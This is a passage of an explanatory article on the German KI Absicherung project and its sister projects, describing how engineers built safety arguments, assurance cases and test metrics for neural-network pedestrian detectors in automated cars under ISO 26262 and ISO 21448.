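# KI Absicherung and Its Sister Projects: Safety Arguments for Machine-Learned Pedestrian Detection

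## The projects, the pedestrian detector and the safety standards

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") was a German research project on how to argue that a neural network which detects pedestrians in camera images is safe enough for an automated car. Carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes worked on it from July 2019 to June 2022, and the federal government paid nearly half the cost. It belonged to the KI Familie, a group of four projects within an initiative of the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA).

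The pedestrian detector is a deep neural network (DNN), a function with many layers whose parameters are learned from data rather than programmed by hand. Developers collect images in which the position of every pedestrian is known, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step until the network's output is close to those positions.

Conventional car software begins with a specification, and testers check the finished program against it. No such specification exists for the appearance of a pedestrian, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. The instruction "Detect a pedestrian on the road" leaves open whether a child on a scooter or someone bent over a pram counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the detection has to work, and how much of the body a parked van may hide. Engineers can put numbers on distance and occlusion, but for the rest they use training images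 in place of a written specification. DNNs are attractive for this job because they work where nobody can write the rules down, but this also means that testers have no detailed set of rules to check them against.

In the talk *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, Hüger (2021), an engineer at Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, argued that driving a prototype, even for a very long time, will not by itself make its safety plausible, especially because software updates keep changing the car. Kilometres that a fleet drove with last year's network are weak evidence about the safety of this year's. The network also has to meet higher demands than it would in a car with driver assistance. According to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*, the car has to reach the customary level of functional safety without a driver who takes over in an emergency.

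### Who did what

Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was its deputy and coordinated the science. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives a total budget of €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action paid €19.2 million. It lists 24 partners, including Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF and Intel. Fraunhofer IAIS (2020) listed 25, including Hella Aglaia and Visteon, which are missing from the final list. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* lists 28, probably because it adds three external technology firms and the project-management company.

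The stated aim was to make the safety of AI-based functions for highly automated driving provable, using a method that the whole industry would accept. Hüger's slides show why agreement was a goal in itself. They depict "AI Land" and "Safety Land" as separate territories, with established safety processes that do not carry over between them. The machine-learning specialists knew how to raise a detection score and the safety engineers knew what a safety argument has to contain, but they had no common language for using the score in the argument.

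*KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz 2022), the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on its share of the work, describes five subprojects. The first built the pedestrian detectors as realistic objects of study, not as products. The second generated synthetic street scenes with a chain of tools that turned formal descriptions of traffic scenes into simulated sensor data. Because the exact position of every pedestrian in a simulation is known, the partners could check a detector's output against it. A working group in this subproject looked for corner cases, situations in which the detector fails although correct behaviour could have been expected. The group also collected the partners' requests for images, and merged and ranked them before anyone generated a scene.

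The third subproject assembled a toolbox of safety measures, meaning anything that reduces or controls a weakness of the DNN. It sorted them by how much access to the network they need. Some treat it as a black box, some use partial or full knowledge of its inner workings, and some change the network itself. In September 2021, Hüger reported that about 80 measures were being developed and evaluated. In the fourth subproject, safety engineers described the conditions of use, set the safety goals, worked out the overall argument and wrote a test strategy. The fifth handled management, publicity and contact with standards committees, including the one that later produced ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles.

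The sister projects started one after another. Mercedes-Benz led KI Delta Learning, and the University of Stuttgart's *New and efficient AI training methods* (2023) reports on its final presentation. According to DLR's *KI-DeltaLearning*, the project ran from January 2020 to December 2022, and its partners looked for ways to let a trained network relearn only the differences, or "deltas", when the vehicle, region or weather changed. BMW led KI Data Tooling from April 2020 to December 2023. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, by Liesner, Schicktanz and colleagues (2024), gives its aim as a complete supply of camera, lidar and radar data for training and validating AI driving functions. Continental led KI Wissen ("AI knowledge"), which ran from January 2021 to December 2023, according to Automotive Agentur's *KI Wissen* (2023). Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt*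 (2024) describes the project as an attempt to build existing knowledge, such as traffic rules and physical laws, into data-driven networks.

DLR took part in all four projects and was responsible for passing information and data between them. For example, KI Data Tooling used a synthetic dataset from KI Absicherung until it had generated its own data.

### The detector and the system around it

Every safety argument in the project refers to one use case. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes it as single-frame pedestrian detection from camera data or lidar data, which measures distance with laser light. "Single-frame" means that the network processes each image with no memory of earlier ones. The project plan was somewhat wider. Gimm and Schicktanz mention detection from image sequences from a single camera, and a separate work package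 on tracking pedestrians in three dimensions using simulated depth data.

The project's setting was the urban junction. The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving function is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as the type of road, the weather and the light. The ODD is unusually important for a DNN, because a claim such as "the detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians" has no meaning unless it specifies which pedestrians, where and in what light. The project therefore divided the junction into elements (road users, objects, weather, lighting) and defined the dimensions along which each can vary. The partners planned to put these into an ontology, a formal catalogue of things and their relations, and to document known physical effects and connections between the influences.

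Partners built five kinds of detector, which differ in what the network outputs. Hüger's slides assign them as follows.

| Variant | Output | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2D bounding box | a rectangle around each pedestrian in the image | Opel |
| 3D bounding box | a box in space, with position and size | BMW |
| Semantic segmentation | a class for every pixel, such as "person" or "road" | Intel |
| Instance segmentation | the pixels of each individual person | ZF |
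| 3D pose estimation | the posture of the body | Heidelberg University |

The Technical University of Munich also contributed 3D detection and pose estimation, according to TUM's *Safeguarding of AI based perception for autonomous driving*. The choice of variant affects the safety argument because it determines what counts as an error. A semantic segmentation can label most of the "person" pixels in a crowd correctly and still miss a child at the edge, whereas a box detector either produces a box for the child or does not.

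The detector was meant to work as part of a larger system. Hüger's drawing of the assumed system shows the camera image passing through pre-processing, the DNN, and post-processing of the DNN's output. It also includes a monitor and a supervisor that performs a plausibility check. The drawing does not specify what these components contain. The project's safety engineers filled in part of this for one worked example by assuming that the quality of the camera signal is known and that a component after the DNN compares detections over time and against radar and lidar.

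That last assumption makes the network's task considerably easier. Hüger gives 20 hertz as the rate at which an automated car processes its surroundings. At 50 km/h the car travels about 0.7 metres between two images, so it loses little braking distance when a pedestrian drops out of one image and reappears in the next, provided the later component bridges the gap. Ten misses in a row last half a second, in which the car travels about 7 metres. Gimm and Schicktanz give a fitting example of a safety goal, that every relevant pedestrian is recognised early enough for the car to brake or steer clear. The network's test results are for single images, so the safety argument has to connect them to this goal about people and braking distances.

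### ISO 26262: hazards from malfunctions

Two standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, the older one, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, identifies two causes of malfunction that the standard addresses. Random hardware errors occur when a component wears out or a memory cell flips. Systematic errors are mistakes in the design of hardware or software, and they recur under the same conditions.

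Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard and risk analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity, or how bad the injuries would be;
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter;
- controllability, or how well the driver or other people could still avert the harm.

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Functions with no bearing on safety are labelled QM and need only ordinary quality management. Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, assign it the hazard's ASIL, and pass that level down through the technical requirements to individual pieces of software.

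If an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian at an urban junction, the hazard rates high on severity because the pedestrian may die, and high on exposure because people cross there all day. It is also hard to control, because no attentive driver is ready to brake and the pedestrian might not jump aside in time. Such a hazard would most likely be rated at or near ASIL D.

DNNs cause difficulty under ISO 26262's requirements for software. These set out properties that good code should have and methods for achieving or checking them, but no target failure rate. The ASIL guides which methods to apply. For example, a program should be free of run-time errors such as faulty pointers or division by zero, and static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, can provide much of the evidence for this. This approach reasonably assumes that programmers' mistakes are in the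 code, so a sufficiently careful examination of it will find most of them.

The code that runs a DNN reveals little about how the network will behave, because it does little more than multiply, add and apply simple functions. Static analysis can find no faults in this code while the network still misses most people in wheelchairs. That behaviour depends on the learned parameters, and a reviewer cannot check individual parameters against requirements. When testing conventional code, a tester can often argue that inputs between two tested values will behave in the same way. A DNN can respond sharply to small changes in an image, so one passed test is weaker evidence about similar images. Hüger noted in 2021 that ISO 26262 had no provisions specific to machine learning and that the topic was under discussion for a third edition. The standard still applies in full to the chips and to the program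 code around the parameters.

### SOTIF: hazards without a malfunction

The other standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can be omissions in the specification or shortcomings in the performance of the elements that carry out the function. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats and faults that fall under ISO 26262.

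KI Absicherung had to work without the finished standard, which ISO published at the end of June 2022, just as the project was closing. Until then the partners used a preliminary specification from 2019 and a draft, ISO's *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), which was open for voting from 20 January to 14 April 2021. The foreword of the published edition, ISO (2022), lists the main changes since 2019: the scope now includes all levels of driving automation, the definitions are partly new, mainly to clarify the hazard model, and an additional clause covers the period after end users start using the function. The wider scope and the clause on operation suit a project about highly automated cars and run-time monitoring. The boundary with ISO 26262, on which the project's reasoning depends, also appears in the published edition. According to ISO's status code, the standard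 has been due for revision since October 2025.

The project took from the drafts a simple way of sorting traffic scenarios, by whether they are safe or unsafe for the function and whether the engineers know about them. If the engineers know that low sun blinds the camera at a certain kind of junction, they can retrain the network, add a second sensor or exclude such conditions from the ODD, and the scenario moves from "known unsafe" to "known safe". They can reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios by studying triggering conditions, the properties of a scene that expose an insufficiency, but no one can list the scenarios that remain.

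Some risk always remains, so the SOTIF draft required an acceptance criterion for every hazard, a measurable limit that must be met for the remaining risk to count as acceptable. It left each manufacturer to derive these limits for its own system and break them down into targets for components such as the pedestrian detector. This is a large shift from the ASIL route, in which ISO 26262 prescribes diligence for software but no numerical limit. The draft did not say how to justify such a limit for a DNN. Even so, the SOTIF approach fits learned functions much better because it presupposes that a function will sometimes fall short. Hüger called it highly relevant for perception systems that nobody can fully specify.

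### One missed pedestrian under both standards

Suppose a woman in a dark coat, under an open umbrella, steps out from behind a parked van in the evening, and the car does not brake. A memory cell in the car's computer may have flipped and corrupted the network's parameters, so the detector produced no bounding box for her even though it had found her in every test. Or a programmer may have swapped two colour channels in the pre-processing. Both are malfunctions, and engineers following ISO 26262 would guard against them with error-correcting memory, redundant hardware and code review.

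It is just as possible that all the hardware and software worked as designed. Perhaps the training images contained few umbrellas, the network's confidence in the detection fell below the threshold, and the post-processing discarded it. An investigator using only ISO 26262 would find no fault. Under SOTIF, this is a performance insufficiency, with the umbrella and the poor light as triggering conditions. The requirement may also have been inadequate. If it covered only pedestrians with at least half of the body visible, and the van hid more than half, the network met it.

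The harm and the safety goal are the same in all of these cases, but neither standard covers them all. ISO 21448 excludes the flipped memory cell, and ISO 26262 has no category for the umbrella case. Some causes could fall under either standard. If training images were labeled wrongly, so that pedestrians with umbrellas counted as background, one could call that a systematic development error or an insufficiency of the trained function. The project's engineers counted limitations of the training data among the causes of insufficiencies, which puts them under ISO 21448 (SOTIF), where most of the project's effort went.

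A manufacturer therefore needs one argument that covers both kinds of cause. The assurance case is the document that sets out this argument. It contains the claim that the system is acceptably safe, the reasoning that breaks this claim down, the assumptions made along the way, and the evidence (test reports, data analyses and other work products) that supports the lowest claims. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) describes how KI Absicherung starts from the risks and builds the assurance case out of evidence, which it arranges in a diagram notation called Goal Structuring Notation.

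Gimm and Schicktanz report that work on the argument began from the premise that it is hard to argue that a DNN is safe without additional measures. The partners then worked through the derivation as an example, and did not claim a complete proof of safety for any actual pedestrian detector.

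## How the safety argument is built

### Earlier patterns for learned functions

KI Absicherung built on a form of argument that predated the project by two years. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) used the structure of an assurance case to work out what a manufacturer has to show when a driving function depends on machine learning. They focused on functional insufficiencies of the perception network and on the evidence that could help address them. They also proposed a safety contract for the network, stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold.

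Two years later, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, presented a reusable pattern, which they adapted from one for medical diagnosis systems. Its top claim is that the trained model has the required safety properties, to the required degree, in a defined environment. The pattern marks six places where a critic could reasonably doubt the argument and where the developers therefore owe a separate argument for confidence. They have to show that:

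- the assumptions about the ODD and about the neighbouring components are valid;
- the performance they demand of the network is enough for the safety of the whole system;
- the training process, the type of model and its settings lead to a function that meets its requirements;
- the training data are sufficient for this;
- the test data are sufficient to support the claim about performance;
- the results on those test data are sufficient to support it.

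Only engineers who know the whole vehicle can settle the assumptions and the required performance. The remaining points concern the network itself, and the paper is most precise about the two that deal with testing.

Let I be the set of all inputs the network could meet, M(i) its output for input i, and A(i) the condition that i satisfies the contract's assumptions. G(i, M(i)) means that the output keeps the guarantee, for example that the box around a pedestrian is in the right place. The developers want to claim that, for inputs satisfying A, the probability ρ of keeping the guarantee is above a required value, the contract performance. Nobody can run the network on every possible street scene, so they take a sample s that also satisfies A and compute a measurement E(s), in the simplest case the share of tests passed. The argument then depends on an implication:

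E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > contract performance

Suppose the network passes 98 percent of its tests on images of partly hidden pedestrians. The safety argument uses this result to support a claim about partly hidden pedestrians at every junction in the operational design domain (ODD), but the test result alone does not justify that inference. Burton and colleagues divide the missing justification into four claims: that the sample can expose the faults that matter, that it represents the whole range of inputs, that the measured quantity correlates with the performance the contract requires, and that the result carries over to inputs on which the network fails for unforeseen reasons.

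They tested this on partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs that respond to particular patterns) that respond to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. The ten feature maps they list were active in 80 to 85 percent of cases before masking and in 5 to 25 percent afterwards.

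Parts of the network evidently depended on legs being visible, which a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed. If the test images rarely show people behind pushchairs or low walls, a network with this weakness could still score well. The experiment is only suggestive, though, because the researchers had picked the feature maps for their response to the lower body and did not report how many of the masked pedestrians the network then missed.

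They were sceptical of ordinary test sets. The test images probably share the biases of the training images, rare critical cases may be missing even from a representative sample, and the size of the set limits the level of performance it can support. They also examined a technique that exhaustively searches the neighbourhood of an image for small disturbances that change the output. The search is sound within the chosen neighbourhood, but its result depends on the starting images, and its relation to overall performance is unclear. They concluded that each technique alone contributes only a little to an assurance case, but hoped that a combination would be convincing. Their formula allows for a combination by requiring several measurements to reach their targets at once, but it gives no rule for setting those targets.

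### Safety concerns

To combine tests sensibly, engineers need to know which weaknesses to test for. KI Absicherung organised the search for these weaknesses around safety concerns, which are underlying properties of DNNs, their data or their metrics that may impair safety. A safety concern can exist for a long time without causing an error. For example, an overconfident network may work well for days, until one unusual image leads it to classify a pedestrian as a traffic sign with 99 percent confidence.

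The project drew its concerns from three papers published in 2020. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, listed five weaknesses of DNNs:

- lack of generalisation, when the images differ from the training data, for example because of other weather or clothing;
- lack of robustness against disturbances such as dust or squashed insects on the camera lens;
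- lack of explainability, because nobody can say which rules led to an output;
- lack of plausibility, such as a pedestrian in a physically impossible position or a false detection with high confidence;
- lack of efficiency, which limits how many redundant networks fit on the car's hardware.

They attributed these weaknesses partly to the technology's principles, which they accepted as given, and partly to development decisions, which engineers can change. They also claimed that the five categories cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively. That may be true, but the categories are so broad that almost any fault would fit into one of them, so a tester learns little from classifying a fault this way.

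In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and two other Bosch engineers found most earlier work too general. They listed the concerns at a more technical level, discussed possible countermeasures and pointed out where these were still missing.

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) derives safety requirements from four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. The earlier *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2019) had listed two properties of the network, robustness and internal logic, alongside two engineering tasks, representative test cases and failure detection. Schwalbe's dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the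 Safety Assurance* (2022), distinguishes three types of error: poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. It omits black-box nature, which seems right because an opaque network can still be correct, although its errors are harder to find.

In 2021 Hüger presented the project's synthesis of the three 2020 papers, which groups the concerns by whether they relate to data, DNN characteristics or metrics. Schwalbe later listed twelve concerns, one of which fits none of these groups.

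| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Data | labelling quality; separation of training and test data; representativity; inadequate specification of the ODD; distributional shift over time; unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |
| DNN characteristics | unreliable confidence information; brittleness; incomprehensible behaviour; insufficient plausibility |
| Metrics | lack of safety-relevant metrics |
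| Others | lack of algorithmic efficiency |

Four of the five weaknesses named by Sämann and colleagues reappear here under similar names. The fifth, generalisation, is missing because the project treated insufficient generalisation as the functional insufficiency in the sense of SOTIF, and the safety concerns as the reasons for it. In the resulting chain, as Schwalbe draws it, a triggering event such as snow leads a network that generalises insufficiently to produce an erroneous output. The car then takes an unsafe control action, such as not braking, and a hazard arises.

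This chain shows how a weakness such as brittleness leads to a hazard, which gave the machine-learning specialists and the safety engineers part of the common language they had lacked. A later Bosch paper, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), still recommends structuring safety work around the concerns because they were designed to fit ISO 21448.

The entry for metrics differs from the rest because a poor metric can hide important misses but does not cause them. An average over all pedestrians, for example, gives the same weight to a man on the pavement 80 metres away as to a child in front of the bumper.

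Arguing from a list of concerns leaves two problems. It is hard to show that the list is complete, since a new type of network or sensor may introduce a weakness that nobody has recorded. The list also sets no limits, so testers know to look for brittleness but not how much is tolerable. Many of the available metrics lack limits too. For example, testers can measure what share of a network's neurons a set of test images activates, but there is no experience from which to judge what share would be enough.

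### From specification to assurance case

Mock's integrated approach uses the safety concerns to link the development of the AI function with the analysis of its risks. Hüger included the diagram of this approach in his talk.

Development begins with a specification that describes what the customer gets, the system architecture, the AI function's task, and the ODD with its "ground contexts", the road layouts in which the scenes take place. According to Nagel's final report on Valeo's part of the project, the partners assessed 19 road layouts, including two from the area around Kronach in Bavaria, and picked two for the next batch of synthetic images.

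The safety engineers analyse the risks of the function, identify hazards and set safety goals to address them. To connect these goals to the detector, the partners used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats the car as a set of controllers and identifies which of their actions could cause harm. Valeo's analysis focused on one unsafe control action, in which the car does not brake although a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at its current speed. The engineers then looked for loss scenarios, which are the ways this could happen.

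The partners derived requirements for the detector from the analysis and revised them over several rounds. In 2020 they worked on making the requirements unambiguous and adding figures that a test could check. In 2021 Valeo split the requirements into "atomic aspects", each containing only one safety property, and the partners agreed on metrics for these with the machine-learning specialists.

Developers apply safety measures at every stage of development, from choosing training data to maintaining the finished network. The diagram groups these measures into data, the DNN, architecture and testing, and attaches metrics to each. Sämann and colleagues describe many possible measures. Developers can add deliberately disturbed images to the training data, or change the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that pedestrians in the car's path count for more. They can also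 run several different networks side by side. After training, they can examine heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a decision, and may find that the network relies on only part of the body.

A measure supports the safety argument only when a metric shows that it has reduced the safety concern in question. Developers could, for example, add thousands of disturbed images without making the network more robust. The assurance case connects the metric results with the requirements and safety goals.

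For most of the project, one connection in this scheme was missing. The safety engineers derived requirements from hazards, the machine-learning specialists worked on safety concerns, and in 2022 it was still an open question how the two belonged together. Nagel describes the solution that Valeo worked out in the project's last six months. Each loss scenario now has four parts:

- the causal factors, which include the safety concerns;
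- the event that triggers them;
- the possible consequences;
- a machine-learning safety requirement that follows from these.

If the detector meets the requirement, the engineers conclude that the loss scenario will not occur and that its causal factors are under control. When a robustness test fails, they can trace which loss scenario it leaves open and see how the failure affects the safety goal. But if the requirement covers blur and noise and omits low sun, a network can meet it and still be unreliable in the evening. The engineers also need to have found all the relevant loss scenarios. Valeo searched for more in 2021 to make the analysis complete. STPA makes such a search systematic, but it cannot show that nothing is missing.

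The partners also gave up their original plan for structuring the evidence, which had three strategies. These would show that the specification was sufficient, that the data were sufficient, and that the developers had implemented the function correctly and with adequate performance. At the start of the second main phase, in the first half of 2021, the partners judged this plan less promising and began to concentrate on producing pieces of argument for individual weaknesses and fitting them into the overall safety argument.

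### A causal model and four categories of evidence

The project's engineers used a model from research on dependable computing to decide what kinds of evidence they needed. In that model, a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, which may lead to a failure. For the pedestrian detector, a failure means that the network does not fulfil its safety contract, and the erroneous state is an insufficiency of the trained network, such as brittleness. The insufficiency can result from faults in execution, gaps in the training data, differences between those data and the world, or a type of network that cannot represent the task accurately.

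"Failure" has a narrower meaning here than in the paper by Sämann and colleagues, where it means misbehaviour of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason. The detector can break its contract without harming anyone if a later component compensates.

In this model, engineers can intervene at two points. During design, they can reduce the network's insufficiencies by removing their causes, for example by filling gaps in the training data. During operation, they can keep the remaining insufficiencies from causing harm, for example with a monitor that discards unfamiliar images. However, balanced training data is difficult to collect because critical traffic scenes are rare, and a monitor that recognises a problem helps only if the car can then respond safely.

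This leads to four categories of evidence, two about the network as it is and two about what engineers have done in design and operation to address its weaknesses.

| Category | What the evidence has to show | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | how often the finished detector still fails | share of pedestrians missed in junction images | testers can try only a small part of the possible inputs, and the network may behave differently between them |
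| Evaluation of insufficiencies | whether the network has a particular weakness | drop in the detection rate on blurred images | testers find only the weaknesses they look for |
| Design-time controls | that a measure in development was effective | fewer misses after training with more umbrellas | the effect on overall performance is often impossible to measure |
| Operation-time controls | that a measure during driving is effective | share of unfamiliar images that a monitor recognises | the monitor can itself miss a dangerous image |

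Testers cannot try enough representative scenes at a real junction for residual failure rates to be sufficient evidence on their own, so the other categories of evidence have to compensate.

Evidence about a detector's insufficiencies can strengthen or weaken the evidence about its failure rates. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians in clear images and 20 percent when the images are slightly blurred. The 2 percent figure is still correct for clear images, but it is a poor guide to how the detector will perform in a car with a wet lens. If the rate hardly changes under blur, noise and altered colours, there is more reason to trust it outside the test set.

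Evidence about design-time controls is often qualitative. Developers may be unable to say how many accidents a better set of training images prevents, but they can measure how thoroughly those images cover the ODD. For operation-time controls, they need to show that the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images and that the data they used to build and test it were adequate. These results come in different units, and some are not numbers, so there is no obvious way to combine them into one probability of missing a pedestrian.

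### Evidence workstreams

To produce this evidence, the project formed evidence workstreams, in which specialists in machine learning, data, testing and safety worked on a weakness together. The procedure has four roles:

- the method developer implements a safety measure, specifies the data it needs and proposes metrics for it;
- the data engineer creates and manages the dataset and estimates how well it covers the conditions of use;
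- the test engineer specifies the tests, including the images and metrics they require;
- the safety engineer checks that the measure and the test results are valid and turns them into evidence for the assurance case.

The work starts from a catalogue of measures for design or operation. For each insufficiency, method developers and safety engineers rank the candidate measures and choose some. The test engineer designs tests of their effectiveness, while the method developer and the safety engineer define metrics that take safety into account. The data engineer checks whether there are enough suitable images for a statistically significant result. The team implements the measures only after these steps, then runs the tests and compares the results.

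If a measure is effective enough, the developers add it to the system and the safety engineer uses the test results in the argument. If not, the team can combine it with other measures or optimise it and test again. They can also take a new measure from the catalogue and return to designing the tests. If weaknesses still remain, the engineers may have to revise the requirements or add a component to the system.

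Fixing the tests before implementation is sensible because it makes it harder to choose a flattering metric afterwards. But a team that tries twenty measures on the same images may well find one that passes by luck, so later rounds need fresh test images.

The project plan also included a more demanding test of the measures. Partners would deliberately train defective networks, for example with daytime images only, or with scenes in which all pedestrians wear yellow and nothing else is yellow, and see which measures exposed which defects. This is a good test because the partners know the defects in advance, which is hardly ever the case with a network's natural weaknesses.

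Before the workstreams, the partners held evidence workshops, starting in June 2020. Each workshop covered one promising measure and brought its developers together with a "safety buddy" from the team working on the argument. According to Nagel, the safety buddy for one method talked to its developers, drew a diagram of how the method could support a safety claim, and discussed the diagram with the workshop. After three review meetings in the first half of 2021, the partners switched to workstreams, each of which examined several measures with something in common, usually the safety concern they address. One workstream dealt with brittleness and another with unreliable confidence information.

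The change matters for the argument because people in a workstream on brittleness have to ask whether all the measures together leave the network robust enough. Participants in a workshop on one measure tend to ask what that measure is good for, and there is nearly always some answer.

Valeo's plan for including confidence values shows how such work connects with the rest of the argument. The workstream on unreliable confidence information had to find out how to make a network's confidence values trustworthy. The safety engineers then had to establish what the car uses these values for and whether that use is safe. Even well-calibrated values can be dangerous if the next component discards every detection with a confidence below 90 percent.

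### One branch of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation

The project drew its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram has three main elements. A goal is a claim that needs support, a strategy is the method for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and evidence supports the goals at the bottom. Authors can attach context, assumptions and justifications to any of these elements. The diagram looks like an upside-down tree, with the most general claim at the top.

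The following branch is a simplified version of the structure that Nagel describes, with low sun as an illustrative loss scenario.

1. Goal: the system detects relevant pedestrians in time for the car to brake. The context is the urban junction in the ODD, with a definition of which pedestrians are relevant.
2. Strategy: consider each unsafe control action. One of them is that the car does not brake although a pedestrian is in the critical zone.
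3. Goal: the output of the pedestrian detector does not lead to this unsafe control action.
4. Strategy: consider each loss scenario for the detector. In one of them, low sun brightens the image, and a brittle network produces no box for the pedestrian.
5. Goal: the detector achieves its required performance under specified changes in brightness. This is the machine-learning safety requirement.
6. Strategy: compare the detector's performance on normal images with its performance on copies that have artificially altered brightness. The assumption is that the alteration resembles real sunlight closely enough.
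7. Evidence: a test report with both results.

A critic can start at the test report and ask at each step up whether the lower elements are enough to support the one above. The report shows how the detector performs on altered copies of certain images. This supports the requirement only if real low sun has similar effects, which is uncertain because a camera facing the sun may also suffer from glare that a change in brightness does not reproduce. The requirement covers only one loss scenario, so the goal above it needs further branches for rain, occlusion, unusual clothing and everything else the engineers have identified. The top goal also depends on components outside the detector, such as the one that decides when to brake.

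Burton and colleagues' confidence arguments apply most directly to the step from the test report to the requirement. This step requires showing that the images could have exposed the weakness and that the results hold for scenes outside the test. A GSN diagram makes it easier to see where such an argument is missing, but it does not supply one, and it looks the same whether the test report is good or poor.

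The full diagram was too large for one team to write. Valeo used safety contracts to attach the smaller arguments to it, so that the people writing the upper part could rely on a guarantee without knowing how a specialist team had justified it. The partners also wrote general patterns for recurring arguments. The argument for robustness is much the same for noise, blur and changes in brightness, so the brittleness workstream could fill in one pattern three times with different tests.

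In the project's last year, the partners gathered the smaller arguments and looked for places to attach them to the overall diagram. They left out Valeo's argument for a method called Meta LRP because there was no experimental evidence that the method worked. They also left out the example with which they had first practised working all the way down from a safety goal to a metric. It addressed possible misclassifications caused by pixels outside a pedestrian's bounding box. It would have fit in the diagram, but it was very simplified, concerned a monitor rather than the detector itself, and followed the strategy that the partners had since abandoned.

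## Evidence from measured detection errors

The most direct evidence about a pedestrian detector is a count of its errors. Testers run it on images in which they know the position of every pedestrian, and record which ones it misses. The result falls under residual failure rates, the first of the project's four categories of evidence. It depends on how the testers define a pedestrian and a detection, and the instruction "detect a pedestrian on the road" doesn't define either term.

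In 2020 Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, argued that explicit and concrete safety requirements should drive the assurance of learned models. One example they gave of a hazardous event was a car failing to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. KI Absicherung's engineers wrote their requirements for the detector as a safety contract.

### An example safety contract

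The engineers' example applies to a detector that draws bounding boxes. They presented it as an illustration and noted that it might be incomplete.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Input domain | all situations in an urban environment in which pedestrians could be within range of the car's sensors |
| Assumptions | safety-relevant pedestrians measure between 50 cm and 250 cm and are between 3 m and 50 m away |
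| Guarantees | in each frame, the bounding box is accurate to within 20 cm; the detector finds the pedestrian whenever other objects hide less than 50% of the body; the confidence score of a successful classification is at least 70% |

The contract also relies on the project's assumptions about the camera signal and about the later component that checks the detections.

A tester can decide most cases with these figures. A man 30 metres away with 40 percent of his body, including his legs, hidden behind a pushchair counts as a pedestrian, and the detector has to find him. A man 60 metres away does not count yet. The woman who steps out from behind a parked van is within range, but more than half of her body is hidden, so the guarantee does not cover her. Another part of the car has to protect her, for example by slowing down beside parked vans.

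The contract does not define "size", and if it means height, someone lying on the road after a fall is probably below 50 cm. The contract also excludes a child who runs out two metres in front of a slow car, because the child is too close. The 20 cm requirement is awkward to test because a box in an image has a position in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, 20 cm covers 80 pixels at a distance of 5 metres but only 8 at 50 metres. Testers therefore need the true distance of every pedestrian, which a simulator provides but an ordinary street photograph does not. The scheme of "atomic aspects" that Nagel describes would make position, occlusion and confidence separate requirements.

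The contract also sets no limit on how often the detector may violate it. The engineers considered an error-free DNN infeasible, so each contract needs an acceptance criterion, a limit on the probability that the guarantees fail. For the car as a whole, the technical report ISO/TR 4804 gives two criteria: the car should be demonstrably safer than an average human driver, and it should pose no unreasonable risk. To derive a limit for the detector from these criteria, engineers would have to know how often human drivers hit pedestrians in comparable situations and how many of the detector's misses the later component catches, and then decide how much of the remaining risk to allow the detector. The project's engineers regarded the level of acceptable risk as an open problem that also depends on the law and on what society accepts.

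### Hits, misses and the overlap of two boxes

Testers sort the results into three groups. A true positive is a box that matches a real pedestrian, a false positive is a box without a matching pedestrian, and a false negative is a pedestrian without a matching box. They do not count true negatives, the places where there is neither a pedestrian nor a box, because every image contains a practically unlimited number of them. Two common scores follow from the three counts:

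precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

To decide whether a box matches a pedestrian, testers usually compute intersection-over-union (IoU). If D is the area of the detector's box and G the area of the true box, then

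IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

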